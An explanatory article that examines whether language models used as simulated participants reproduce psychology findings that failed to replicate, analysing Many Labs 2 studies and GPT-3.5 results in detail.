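# Do language models reproduce psychology findings that failed to replicate?

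## Failed replications and simulated participants

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Some social scientists now use these models instead of recruiting volunteers. They give a model the text of a psychology experiment, collect its answer a thousand times or so, and analyse the answers as if each came from a different person. These runs of the model, called simulated participants, are quick and cheap to collect.

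When psychologists repeat published experiments with new participants, about half of the findings fail to replicate. Many of the original papers are famous, and models' training data very probably includes them. A model might therefore give answers that match a finding that does not hold in people, and a researcher who relied on the model would wrongly take the finding as confirmed. To test whether this happens, researchers first need criteria for when a finding has failed to replicate in people and when a model has reproduced it.

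### Findings, significance and effect size

An original finding is the effect reported in the first published study. A typical example comes from a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Zhong and Liljenquist, which *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) describes and then retests. Zhong and Liljenquist tested the idea that moral wrongdoing makes people want to wash. They had 27 people copy out a first-person story in which the narrator either helped or sabotaged a coworker. Everyone then rated how desirable some cleansing products were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.95 among people who had copied the sabotage story and 3.75 among those who had copied the helping story.

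Two groups of 13 or 14 people will nearly always differ a little by chance. A significance test gives the probability, written p, of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the story had no effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, and in the cleansing experiment it was 0.01.

Because p depends on the number of people as well as on the strength of the effect, researchers report strength separately. The usual measure is Cohen's d:

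d = (average in one condition − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from their average. In one of Klein and colleagues' experiments, about 8,000 people read about an accident with a tray of glasses. In one version a man knocked the tray over and hurt a baby; in the other the baby knocked it over and hurt the man. People rated the responsibility of whoever knocked the tray over, again from 1 to 7, and gave the man 5.41 on average and the baby 3.77. Dividing the difference of 1.64 points by the standard deviation, about 1.7, gives a d of 0.95. This is a large effect, since Klein and colleagues count anything under 0.20 as small.

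Statistical significance depends on sample size as well as the strength of the effect. In another of the repeated experiments, people who read about themselves and others as "consumers" trusted others to save water slightly less than people who read about "individuals". The difference was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.12), but with 6,608 participants, p was below one in a million. A study of 27 people can reach significance only if d is about 0.8 or more. If journals prefer significant results, they will publish small studies mainly when the effects look large, whether the true effect is large, small or absent. Even real effects are therefore likely to look somewhat smaller when the studies are repeated.

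### Many Labs 2

A replication repeats a study's procedure on new people, usually many more of them, to see whether the effect returns. Klein and colleagues did this for 28 findings at once. From more than 100 nominations, they chose short, much-cited experiments that would work in a web browser, and they asked the original authors for materials and advice. Peer reviewers examined the procedures before data collection. The team split the experiments into two batches of about half an hour each, and laboratories gave one batch to each of 125 groups, with 15,305 participants in all from 36 countries and territories. Most findings were tested on 6,000 to 8,000 people, while twelve of the original studies had used fewer than 100.

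A finding counted as replicated if the pooled result was significant and in the same direction as the original. Of the 28 findings, 15 replicated at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and 14 at the much stricter threshold of 0.0001. The median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. A few of the findings that failed to replicate had significant effects in the opposite direction.

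Replications of findings about moral judgment had mixed results. People still find it far more acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five than to push a man into its path (d fell from 2.50 to 1.35, which is still very large). They still call a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional, and this effect was stronger than in the original study. Political conservatives still give loyalty, authority and purity more moral weight than liberals do, though the difference was about half its original size. The cleansing effect did not replicate. Among 7,001 people, those who had copied the sabotage story and those who had copied the kind one both gave the cleansing products an average rating of 3.95.

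### The wider picture in 2026

Klein and colleagues did not pick their 28 findings at random, and they warn against treating their success rate as the rate for psychology. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues came closer to a general estimate in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026). They began with a random selection of papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, but for practical reasons could test only those that a team was willing and able to repeat. The teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers.

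In the replications, 151 of the claims (55%) gave a significant result in the original pattern. With each paper weighted equally, however many claims it had, the rate was 49%, both overall and for the 58 psychology papers alone. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Since 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, both figures are modest, and the second is close to zero. Weak tests cannot explain much of this, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

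The "about half" figure depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria of success to the papers, and the replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate comes from pooling the new data with the original data, so the original success counts toward the result. Under some of the strictest criteria, a replication fails even if its effect is larger than the original. Significance in the same direction gives a rate in the middle of the range, and anyone can apply this criterion to a model's answers as easily as to people's.

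### Why a failed replication is not a disproof

A failed replication repeats a study on new people and finds no significant effect, or one in the opposite direction. It can be misleading if the new sample missed a real effect by chance, the replicators made a mistake, or the two studies differed in an important way that nobody noticed.

For example, in one of the 28 findings, Americans asked to place a rich person on the map of an imaginary city tend to choose the north. In the original study, people from Hong Kong chose the south, apparently because that is where wealthy people live in Hong Kong. Across everyone Klein and colleagues tested, the preference for the north had a d of 0.40. Among people who said that the wealthy lived in the north of their home town, it was 0.99. A laboratory that repeated the experiment only in Hong Kong would have seen the American result reverse, and could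 have wrongly dismissed it.

Defenders of a failed finding often appeal to hidden differences of this sort. Many Labs 2 found little support for that explanation. For 12 of the 28 effects, original authors or reviewers had named in advance the conditions that might matter. Restricting the data to the conditions thought to favour the effect made little difference for nine of the 12. Effects that were absent overall were also typically absent in more than 90% of the separate groups.

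Failures also differ in how much they rule out. Jesper Wulff, an economist who took part in the 2026 study, describes one in Aarhus University's *Replicability under the microscope*. The original paper held that chief executives earn more in industries that new competitors find hard to enter. Wulff's reanalysis with additional data left the matter open: "We could not confidently conclude one way or the other." The cleansing result is far more damaging. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with the data, runs from −0.05 to 0.04, which leaves no room for anything like the original 1.02. A failure of that kind is strong evidence against the finding, at least under the conditions of the test. (The caution applies to successes as well: two studies can share the same design flaw and agree for that reason.)

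### Running an experiment on a language model

*Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2023) prints in full one prompt, the text a researcher gives a model, for an experiment on feelings and risk. The prompt opens with an instruction to replace a blank with a single capital letter. The question that follows is whether you would rather meet and kiss your favourite movie star (A) or receive $50 in cash (B). A short checklist then repeats the instruction about format, and the prompt ends at the point where the model supplies a letter.

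Researchers simulate each participant by sending the prompt afresh, so that nothing carries over from earlier runs. Park and colleagues collected about 1,000 runs for each study. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, collected 1,000 for each set-up. Both teams discarded answers that were not among the permitted letters. They also had to exclude half of the 28 Many Labs 2 experiments, mostly because these relied on pictures, fonts or other things that a text-only prompt cannot include.

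An experiment needs at least two conditions. In the movie-star study, one group chose between a certain kiss and certain cash, while the other chose between a 1% chance of each. In the original study of 40 people, 70% preferred the kiss when it was unlikely and 35% when it was certain. In the replication with 7,218 people, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. With a model, the researcher writes one prompt for each condition and uses each prompt in a separate batch of runs, so each run includes only one version, just as each person was given only one.

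People differ from one another, which is why their answers vary. Runs of one model on one prompt vary only because the program draws each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The model assigns every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z. At temperature T, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(z(k)/T) over all tokens k

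Suppose a model can answer only A or B, and it gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. It picks A in 73% of runs at temperature 1, more than 99% at 0.2, and 62% at 2. A is more likely than B at every temperature, but at a low temperature the model picks A almost every time, even though its preference for A is mild.

Cohen's d divides the difference between conditions by the standard deviation, so when a model's answers hardly vary, a trivial difference produces an enormous d. Saynova and colleagues got values as high as 21.6 at low temperatures. If every run gives the same answer, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined. Park and colleagues call this uniformity the "correct answer" effect, because the model behaves as though a question of taste or morals had one right answer.

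Researchers can also vary the answers by giving each run a different persona. The prompt might tell the model to answer as a 60-year-old conservative woman in one run and as a young left-wing man in the next, in proportions that imitate a real population. This is called silicon sampling, although some researchers use "silicon sample" for any batch of model answers. Personas do not always work as intended. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a guide for psychologists, cites an experiment in which researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea. GPT-4 reproduced known personality differences between the two countries, but GPT-3.5 did not.

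Researchers usually analyze a model's answers with the same test the human study used, such as a t-test for a difference between two averages. A significant difference then supports a claim about how one model, at one temperature, responds to two particular prompts, which is narrower than the claim about a population that a human sample supports. Researchers also choose the number of runs, and with enough of them even a very small effect is significant. A d of about 0.09 is enough with 1,000 runs per condition, and about 0.03 is enough with 10,000, so the size of a simulated effect matters as well as its p value.

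### Four possible outcomes

Saynova and colleagues treat the result in people as the truth and the result in the model as a prediction of it, so each finding falls into one of four cells. The most important cell here is the echo, where the simulated result is significant in the same direction as an original finding that failed to replicate in people, whatever the cause. For example, it would be an echo if a model chose the kiss significantly more often when the kiss was unlikely.

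The number of failed findings a model is counted as reproducing depends on how researchers treat borderline replications and models that give the same answer every time. An original study of 44 people linked sensitivity to disgust with disapproval of gay people. In Many Labs 2 the link was close to zero but still reached p = 0.02. Klein and colleagues call this weakly consistent with the original, whereas Saynova and colleagues list it as a failure. A model that shows the link therefore reproduces a failed finding on Saynova and colleagues' list, but makes a correct prediction if p < 0.05 counts as a successful replication. When a model gives the same answer every time, Saynova and colleagues record it as not showing the finding, so a model that never varies its answers is never counted as reproducing a failed one. Park and colleagues exclude such cases.

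| | Simulated participants show the finding | Simulated participants do not show the finding |
|---|---|---|
| **The finding held up in people** | Correct: model and people both show it | Miss: people show it, the model does not |
| **The finding failed in people** | **Echo**: the model shows it, people do not | Correct: neither shows it |

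## Why a model might reproduce a false finding

A model might reproduce a failed finding because its training text included the published result, because the finding sounds plausible, because the wording of the experiment hints at an answer, or because the statistical test detects a trivial difference. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to use simulated participants. If the cause is recall, unpublished experiments should not be affected, but if it is plausibility, they are, since most new hypotheses sound plausible too.

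### Recall of the published result

Besides the original papers, a model's training text probably includes textbooks and news stories that repeat their conclusions, and perhaps the questions used in the experiments. Researchers call this overlap "contamination". Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) warn in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* that a model may then draw on memory of a task instead of making inferences about it.

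A model that recalls a false finding will not necessarily echo it, because each run includes only one condition. Suppose the training text said that people who copied the sabotage story gave cleansing products higher ratings. The model would echo that result only if the sabotage story alone triggered the recall and raised the rating in enough runs. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanStudy-Bench* that memorising a conclusion is very different from reproducing a spread of answers over hundreds of runs. Their ten models could usually identify the twelve classic studies in the test but often failed to reproduce the results, even though all twelve findings were well established in people. Recognising a study is therefore not enough to reproduce its finding. It could still be enough for some echoes, which need only a small shift in the right direction.

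*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a direct test of whether a model recalls a paper's result. The researchers gave a model the paper's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked for the effect size. They counted an answer within 0.05 of the published d as possible contamination. This test would flag a lucky guess, and it would probably miss a model that had retained only the direction of the effect, which is all a model needs to reproduce a false finding.

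Researchers can seldom check the training text, because the developers of the largest models do not publish it. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's agreement with people on experiments in its training text will overstate its agreement on new ones. They cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, in which only one study used new scenarios.

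### Shared intuition

Researchers who report a false finding usually expected it, reviewers found it credible, and readers passed it on. A model trained on the writing of such people might produce the same result even if the paper was not in its training data. For example, English has many phrases that link cleanliness with morality, such as "dirty money" and "a clean conscience". A model that has learned this association might rate soap more highly after a story about sabotage, whether or not people do.

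Saynova and colleagues suggest that the associations a model learns from text may match human behaviour well enough to separate real effects from false ones. But those associations may reflect how people talk more than how they act.

This explanation also has a problem, because false findings are not always plausible. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* describes work by the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, who note that experts are good at predicting which papers will replicate. They suggest that journals accept papers that seem unlikely to replicate because reviewers lower their standards for "interesting" results. If "interesting" means surprising, people would not guess many of these findings from common sense, and a model that has absorbed common sense should not produce them either. Shared intuition would then mainly explain why models reproduce findings that a layperson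 would have guessed. Researchers could check this by asking laypeople to predict each result.

### Cues in the wording

Psychologists usually hide their hypothesis from participants, since people who guess it may act in ways that confirm it. A model's answer depends on the text of the prompt, so a hint there can change the answer a great deal. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a question that begins "Everyone agrees with X." In a model, this opening simply makes words of agreement more likely, but the resulting data look like the conformity a person might show out of a need to belong.

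Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a less obvious kind of cue. They gave GPT-4o mini the current price of a grocery product and had it fill in what the customer had paid last time. When they raised the current price, the model filled in a higher past price too, and a similar prompt produced a higher price for a competing product. These inferences are sensible, but they spoil an experiment meant to change only one price. The problem does not arise with human participants, because their past purchases are fixed before they read the question. Across 40 products, people became less willing to buy as prices rose, whereas simulated purchases first rose and then fell.

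Similarly, in the movie-star experiment, a 1% chance of a kiss might suggest a prize draw, and that alone might lead the model to choose the kiss more often.

Gui and Toubia recommend describing the whole experimental design in the prompt, which improved results for every model they tested. But when testing whether a model is repeating published findings, the full design may reveal the hypothesis or lead the model to retrieve the published result. Rewording the prompt is a milder check. When Liu and colleagues paraphrased their prompts without changing the content, their score for agreement with people moved by at most 8.8 percentage points, while different descriptions of the participant moved it by more than 32. Incidental wording is therefore unlikely to explain their main results, but paraphrasing would not remove a hint in the content itself.

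### Trivial differences that reach significance

An echo can also arise when the model has no tendency towards the finding at all. For two conditions with n runs each, the t-test statistic is

t = d × √(n/2)

and p falls below 0.05 when t is above about 1.96 or below −1.96. The smallest significant effect is therefore

d = 1.96 × √(2/n)

This formula gives a threshold of about 0.09 for 1,000 runs per condition. With 520 runs, the number Park and colleagues used in several two-condition studies, the threshold is 0.12.

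Nearly identical results can count differently when they fall on opposite sides of this threshold. One finding that failed to replicate in Many Labs 2 was that people pursue their goals more eagerly after reading about an orderly natural world. The replication with people gave a d of −0.02. In Saynova and colleagues' simulations, one setting of the small model Qwen 2 7B gave a d of 0.09 with p = 0.0503, which is not significant, while one setting of GPT-4o gave a d of 0.10 with p = 0.033, which counts as an echo.

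Abdurahman and colleagues compare repeated runs to asking one participant the same question many times. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) explains that, for a multiple-choice question, the model's probabilities for the permitted answers already give the result of infinitely many runs, and it reads the answer shares directly from them. More runs therefore make the estimate for one pair of prompts more precise, but add no new participants. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends planning sample sizes around independent units such as distinct prompts. Liu and colleagues instead matched the number of runs to the original human sample, so that nobody could adjust it to create or remove statistical significance.

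Low variation in a model's answers makes the problem worse. Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. The model's variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 43 to 121 times smaller, so its standard deviation was about 7 to 11 times smaller. A difference in scale points that gives a d of 0.02 in people would therefore give a d of 0.13 to 0.22 in the model. A stricter threshold for d only partly helps, because d itself is inflated, so researchers also need to look at the difference in scale points.

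A model can reproduce a false finding by accident. If the true difference between two prompts were exactly zero, 5% of tests would be significant and 2.5% would be significant in the original direction. But the true difference is rarely zero, because models react to irrelevant details. Lin cites an experiment in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. If such differences are equally likely to go in either direction, half of them will match the original finding. More runs make more of these differences significant, so the rate of accidental reproduction rises towards 50%.

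At realistic sample sizes, the baseline depends on how large the meaningless differences are. If they are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the d scale, the expected share of echoes is about 5% with 100 runs per condition, 21% with 1,000 and 39% with 10,000. With 1,000 runs per condition, a model tested on five unrelated failed findings would echo at least one about 70% of the time.

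A count of echoes therefore means little without a count of significant results in the opposite direction. Ten echoes and ten reversals would be consistent with chance, but eighteen echoes and two reversals would need another explanation. Models can easily produce significant results. Hullman and colleagues cite a large comparison in which models gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

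The baseline rises further if researchers try several set-ups and report the one that worked. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compared 252 ways of simulating the same two questionnaires and found that defensible choices of set-up could change the conclusion about how well the simulation matched people.

### Forces against an echo

The training text also includes reports of failed replications. Many Labs 2 appeared years before developers trained the models discussed so far, so a model could have learned the correction as well as the original claim. But the original claim probably appears in more of the text. According to UC San Diego, papers that fail to replicate get 153 more citations on average than papers that replicate, and researchers keep citing the failed findings as if they were true.

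A published correction may not change a model's answers. *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea, 2025) had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful studies, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Judging a paper is a different task from answering as a participant, and newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that corrections cancel out the original claims.

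Assistant training also makes echoes less likely. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Lin notes that this can favour agreement and socially desirable answers. If the same answer is favoured in both conditions of an experiment, the "correct answer" effect hides any difference between them. Models also sometimes refuse to answer, as some of Saynova and colleagues' models did when given an experiment about homosexual kissing.

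The same uniformity can produce a huge effect if the approved answer differs between conditions. Liu and colleagues found this kind of split, with models either matching a human effect closely or missing it almost completely. Saynova and colleagues suggest testing models without assistant training, which would help show how often that training prevents or causes the reproduction of a false finding.

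### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes can operate at once, but they lead to different expectations. If recall depends on familiar wording, it should weaken when an experiment is disguised by changing the names, objects and wording but keeping the design. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models generalise to similar strings of words more reliably than to similar meanings. If so, a model could still give the remembered answer after a small edit reverses the meaning of a scenario.

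If a model is recalling findings from its training text, it should reproduce famous ones more often, but fame is harder to interpret because the corrections of the most famous failures also received the most attention. Unpublished studies avoid this problem, since neither their results nor any corrections can be in the training text. The model has no published finding to reproduce, so the sign to look for is an effect that the researchers predicted and the model shows, but people do not.

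Varying the temperature mainly helps to identify fragile results. Suppose that answer A scores 0.1 higher than B in one condition and 0.1 lower in the other. At temperature 1, the model picks A in 52.5% of runs in the first condition and 47.5% in the second, an effect size (d) of 0.10. At temperature 0.1, the shares are 73% and 27%, and d is 1.04. At temperature 2, d is only 0.05, which would usually go undetected with 1,000 runs per condition. If A instead scores 1 higher than B in one condition and 1.3 higher in the other, d is 0.13 at temperature 1, but at 0.1 practically every run gives A and the effect disappears.

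When a model chooses between two options, changing the temperature cannot change which condition has the higher underlying probability of a given choice. On a rating scale, it can reverse the difference between the conditions' average ratings, because a higher temperature gives more weight to less likely answers. In a study of whether students expect the teacher to call on them when they are unprepared, GPT-4o produced an effect size (d) of 0.18 at temperature 0.5 and −0.17 at temperature 1, both highly significant.

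| Cause of the echo | Famous against obscure studies | Disguised versions | Unpublished studies | Changes of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | More echoes of famous findings, unless the failure is famous too | Fewer echoes | No advantage from memory of the result | Direction mostly stable, size changes |
| **Shared intuition** | Little difference if the findings are equally plausible | Echoes remain | Plausible effects appear, whether or not people show them | Direction mostly stable, size changes |
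| **Cues in the wording** | Little difference if the cues are equally strong | Echoes remain only if the cue does | Effects appear where the text hints at them | Direction mostly stable, size changes |
| **Statistical artefact** | No difference | Direction varies from version to version | About half of significant effects match the prediction | Significance comes and goes, and direction may reverse on rating scales |

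## GPT-3.5 on fourteen Many Labs 2 studies

Park and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in 2023 on text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that is now several generations old. All their experiments came from Many Labs 2, so where the original study and the replication disagreed, the model's answers could match either result or neither.

### Design

Park and colleagues dropped the experiments that could not be presented in a text-only prompt and those that compared national samples. The remaining 14 are all written surveys, and the team concedes that they are not a random selection from the 28.

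For the ten experiments with two separate groups, the team collected 520 runs per group. For the other four, in which every participant answers the same questions, it collected 1,020 or 1,030 runs per experiment. The temperature was 1.0, the default. After exclusions, 14,276 runs remained. The team had to repeat two experiments because of mistakes in its prompts. One prompt had left out the question about political views that the whole analysis depended on.

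Park and colleagues also preregistered the study, filing their plan for the experiments and the analysis in a public archive beforehand. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to try several analyses and report the most striking one. But the plan did not cover the possibility that nearly all runs would give the same answer. This happened in six experiments, which the team could not analyze as planned, so the main results cover the other eight.

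### Results for the eight studies

Most of the effect sizes in the table are values of d. Two of the experiments compare correlations, and for these the measure is Cohen's q:

q = ½ ln[(1 + r₁) ÷ (1 − r₁)] − ½ ln[(1 + r₂) ÷ (1 − r₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations in the two conditions. A positive d or q means the result is in the same direction as the original finding.

| Original finding | Original | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 | Does the model show it? |
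|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed in people** | | | | |
| People pursue goals more eagerly after reading about an orderly world | d = 0.49 | d = −0.02 | d = 0.06 | No |
| Sensitivity to disgust predicts disapproval of gay people | q = 0.70 | q = 0.05 (d = −0.02) | q = −0.09 (d = −0.58) | No |
| Satisfaction with a relationship and with life correlate more strongly if the relationship question comes first | q = 0.48 | q = −0.07 | q = −0.06 | No |
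| People both choose and reject the more extreme of two parents | d = 0.35 | d = −0.13 | d = 2.11 | **Yes (echo)** |
| **Held up in people** | | | | |
| The word "consumers" lowers trust | d = 0.87 | d = 0.12 | d = −0.11 | No |
| People think their own choice about a traffic ticket is more common than others do | d = 0.80 | d = 0.95 | d = 1.27 | Yes |
| Students expect the teacher to call on them when they are unprepared | d = 0.39 | d = 0.18 | d = −2.49 | No, opposite |
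| An expensive scarf seems a more generous gift than a cheap coat | d = 0.69 | d = 0.78 | d = 9.25 | Yes |

GPT-3.5 reproduced one of the four findings that failed to replicate in people and two of the four that replicated. Park and colleagues report this as a success rate of 37.5% (three of eight), compared with 50% for the human replications of the same eight findings.

Park and colleagues print the model's consumer and life-satisfaction results as 0.11 and 0.06, but both effects run in the opposite direction to the findings. The model's average trust ratings were slightly higher for "consumers" (3.40) than for "individuals" (3.34), although the printed 0.11 is close to the 0.12 found in people. Neither effect is significant, so the count does not change.

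The count depends on the disgust study, whose borderline replication Park and colleagues treat as a failure. If it counts as a success, GPT-3.5 reproduced one of the three findings that failed to replicate and two of the five that replicated.

### The custody scenario

The echoed finding comes from an experiment in the psychologist Eldar Shafir's *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993). Participants imagine serving on a jury that must give one of two divorced parents sole custody of their only child. Parent A has average income, health and working hours, a reasonable rapport with the child and a fairly stable social life. Parent B earns more and is very close to the child, but travels a lot for work, has minor health problems and has an extremely active social life. Some participants say which parent should get custody, and others say which should be denied it.

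With only two parents, awarding custody to one amounts to denying it to the other, so the percentages of people who award custody to Parent B and who deny it to Parent B should add up to about 100%. Among Shafir's 170 participants, 64% awarded custody to Parent B and 55% denied it, a total of 119%. Shafir's explanation was that people look for merits when they choose and for faults when they reject, and Parent B has more of both.

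The 7,901 people who answered the question in Many Labs 2 showed a small effect in the opposite direction, with 45.5% awarding custody to Parent B and 47.6% denying it, a total of 93%. *Accentuation and compatibility* (Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 1,026 people and found a total of 101.8%, which is not significantly different from 100%.

When asked which parent should be awarded custody, GPT-3.5 chose the extreme parent in 95.8% of runs. When asked which parent should be denied custody, it chose the same parent in 100% of runs. The two percentages add up to 195.8%, out of a possible 200%.

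### What could produce so large an echo

To choose a parent in 95.8% of runs at temperature 1, the model must give that answer a score about 3.1 higher than the alternative. That preference is too strong to be a trivial difference that reached significance only because there were so many runs. At least four other explanations are possible.

The model may have favoured one position in the list. Shafir's text puts the extreme parent second, and if the prompt kept that order, a model that nearly always picked the second option would produce a total close to 200% whatever the parents were like. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that in newer models, position matters most when two options are close in value. These two parents are close, since people split almost evenly between them. But Park and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 favoured the first option in another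 two-option question, and that bias would make it pick the extreme parent less often here.

The word "deny" may also have had too little effect on the model's answers. If in both conditions the model named the parent it rated more highly, the total would again approach 200%. People make this kind of mistake too. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, say that simple response errors contribute significantly to the difference between choosing and rejecting.

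A model can reproduce this finding from memory more easily than most. Chandrashekar and colleagues count more than 640 citations of Shafir's paper, so the scenario and its results were probably in the training text. In the original data, most people named Parent B in both conditions. A model that had only learned to associate the scenario with "Parent B" would therefore reproduce the finding without comparing the two conditions.

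The model may also have learned the pattern that Shafir proposed. Text about awarding custody probably mentions close relationships more often, and text about denying it probably mentions absence and illness. These associations could lead the model to choose Parent B under both questions.

Swapping the two parents would test the first explanation. If only position mattered, the total for the extreme parent would fall from 195.8% to about 4%, and the average over both orders would be 100%. Park and colleagues reversed the options only in the six experiments with uniform answers, so they did not run this test. Making one parent plainly unfit would test the second explanation. If the model still named the better parent when asked whom to deny custody, it would not be answering the question asked.

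### Is the custody finding false?

Shafir and Cheek argue that the old scenario no longer tests the original idea because people now see the two parents differently. In their 2022 survey, participants rated each attribute from −5 (very bad in a parent) to 5 (very good). "Average working hours" scored 2.03 and "relatively stable social life" 2.62, so the supposedly neutral parent had become rather attractive. Shafir and Cheek then wrote two new versions of the scenario. One, with 552 participants, used mostly new attributes for both parents, and the total for the extreme parent was 128%. The other, with 564 participants, kept the 1993 extreme parent unchanged but made the average parent more neutral, and the total was 119%.

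These results are good evidence for the general idea, since both experiments were preregistered and much larger than the original. The evidence that attitudes changed is weaker. The attribute ratings from before the 1993 study no longer exist, so nobody can compare them with the new ones. Shafir and Cheek also ran the original text themselves in 2021 and did not get the original result.

The human evidence against this finding therefore concerns one particular text. A researcher who had used GPT-3.5 to predict how people today would respond to that text would have been badly wrong. The new experiments do support the weaker conclusion that people sometimes both choose and reject the more extreme option, though much less strongly than the model's answers suggested.

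### The three failed findings that the model did not reproduce

In the goal-pursuit study, participants name a long-term goal, read a passage describing a natural event as either orderly or random, and rate how willing they are to work towards the goal. GPT-3.5 named goals such as becoming fluent in Spanish and achieving financial freedom, and it answered the comprehension questions about the passage correctly. Its average willingness was 6.18 after the orderly passage and 6.09 after the random one, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.29). The difference was in the same direction as in the original study, though, and with about 2,100 runs per condition, a d of only 0.06 would have been significant and counted as an echo.

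The disgust study measures disapproval indirectly. People tend to call a side effect intentional when they disapprove of it, so the researchers described a director whose work encouraged couples to kiss and asked how intentional the encouragement was. The couples were gay in one condition and heterosexual in the other. In the original study, people who were more easily disgusted rated the encouragement of gay kissing as more intentional (r = 0.72), but there was no such link for heterosexual kissing. The average rating was also higher for gay kissing (4.36 versus 2.91). In Many Labs 2, the two averages were almost equal.

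GPT-3.5 reversed the original pattern in the average ratings, giving 4.45 for gay kissing and 5.59 for heterosexual kissing (d = −0.58). The correlation with disgust was slightly negative for gay kissing (r = −0.13) and close to zero for heterosexual kissing (r = −0.04). The difference between these correlations gives the q of −0.09, which is too small to be significant with 520 runs per condition, so the model showed no clear effect on the claim about disgust. Training that rewards unprejudiced answers might explain the reversal, though Park and colleagues did not test this.

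The life-satisfaction study asks people how satisfied they are with their relationship and with their life as a whole. In the original study, the two answers were more strongly correlated when the relationship question came first (r = 0.67) than when it came second (r = 0.32), presumably because the relationship was then on people's minds. Many Labs 2 found a small difference in the opposite direction (0.38 and 0.44). In GPT-3.5, the correlations were −0.49 and −0.45, so runs with higher relationship satisfaction tended to have lower life satisfaction, unlike the people in both studies. The model avoided the false finding only because it failed to simulate how people's two answers are related.

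### Large effects in both directions

The four findings that held up in people help in interpreting the custody result. In one of them, the gift study, people rate the generosity of someone who gives either an expensive scarf or a cheap coat that still costs more than the scarf. The average ratings in Many Labs 2 were 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat. GPT-3.5 gave 5.97 and 3.99, a difference about 2.2 times as large. Its answers also varied only about a fifth as much as people's, which together with the larger difference produces the d of 9.25. With the human standard deviation in place of the model's, d would be about 1.7.

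GPT-3.5's results were closest to people's in the traffic-ticket study. The average estimate of how many others would pay the fine was 73% in runs where the model's answer was to pay and 59% in runs where it was to go to court. The figures for people in Many Labs 2 were 72% and 49%.

In the classroom study, people rated a teacher as slightly more likely to call on them if they had not done the reading (4.58 on average) than if they had (4.14). GPT-3.5 reversed the effect, with ratings of 1.99 and 4.75. The reversal had a d of −2.49, larger in magnitude than the custody effect.

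GPT-3.5 could thus produce an enormous effect that matched no human result, original or replicated, so the size of its custody effect is poor evidence that it had memorised Shafir's finding. Across the four findings that failed to replicate, GPT-3.5 produced one significant result in the original direction (custody) and one in the opposite direction (the average ratings in the disgust study). A model with no special tendency to repeat failed findings could easily produce these results.

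### The "correct answer" effect

In the remaining six experiments, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in at least 99% of runs to a question that the analysis depended on. Park and colleagues chose the 99% threshold after seeing the data and call it arbitrary. The table shows the nine uniform answers, the share of people in Many Labs 2 who gave each one, and the share of runs with that answer when the team reversed the order of the options.

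| GPT-3.5's uniform answer | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a conservative" | 23% | 99.6% | 0% |
| A certain kiss from a movie star is better than $50 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| A 1% chance of the kiss is better than a 1% chance of $50 | 47% | 100% | 54% |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five is impermissible | 83% | 100% | 99.3% |
| I would let a supermarket use footage of me in a commercial | 54% | 99.7% | 92% |
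| I would travel to another shop for a discount on a cheap item | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| I would travel to another shop for the same discount on an expensive item | 32% | 100% | 99.8% |
| A chairman deserves "a lot of blame" for a harmful side effect | 49% | 100% | 94% |
| A chairman deserves "a lot of praise" for a helpful side effect | under 3% | 99.2% | 3.5% |

Five of these six findings replicated in people. The exception is the movie-star study, and GPT-3.5 did not show the original effect there, since every run chose the kiss in both conditions. If that counts as a non-reproduction, as it would for Saynova and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reproduced one of the five findings that failed to replicate in people.

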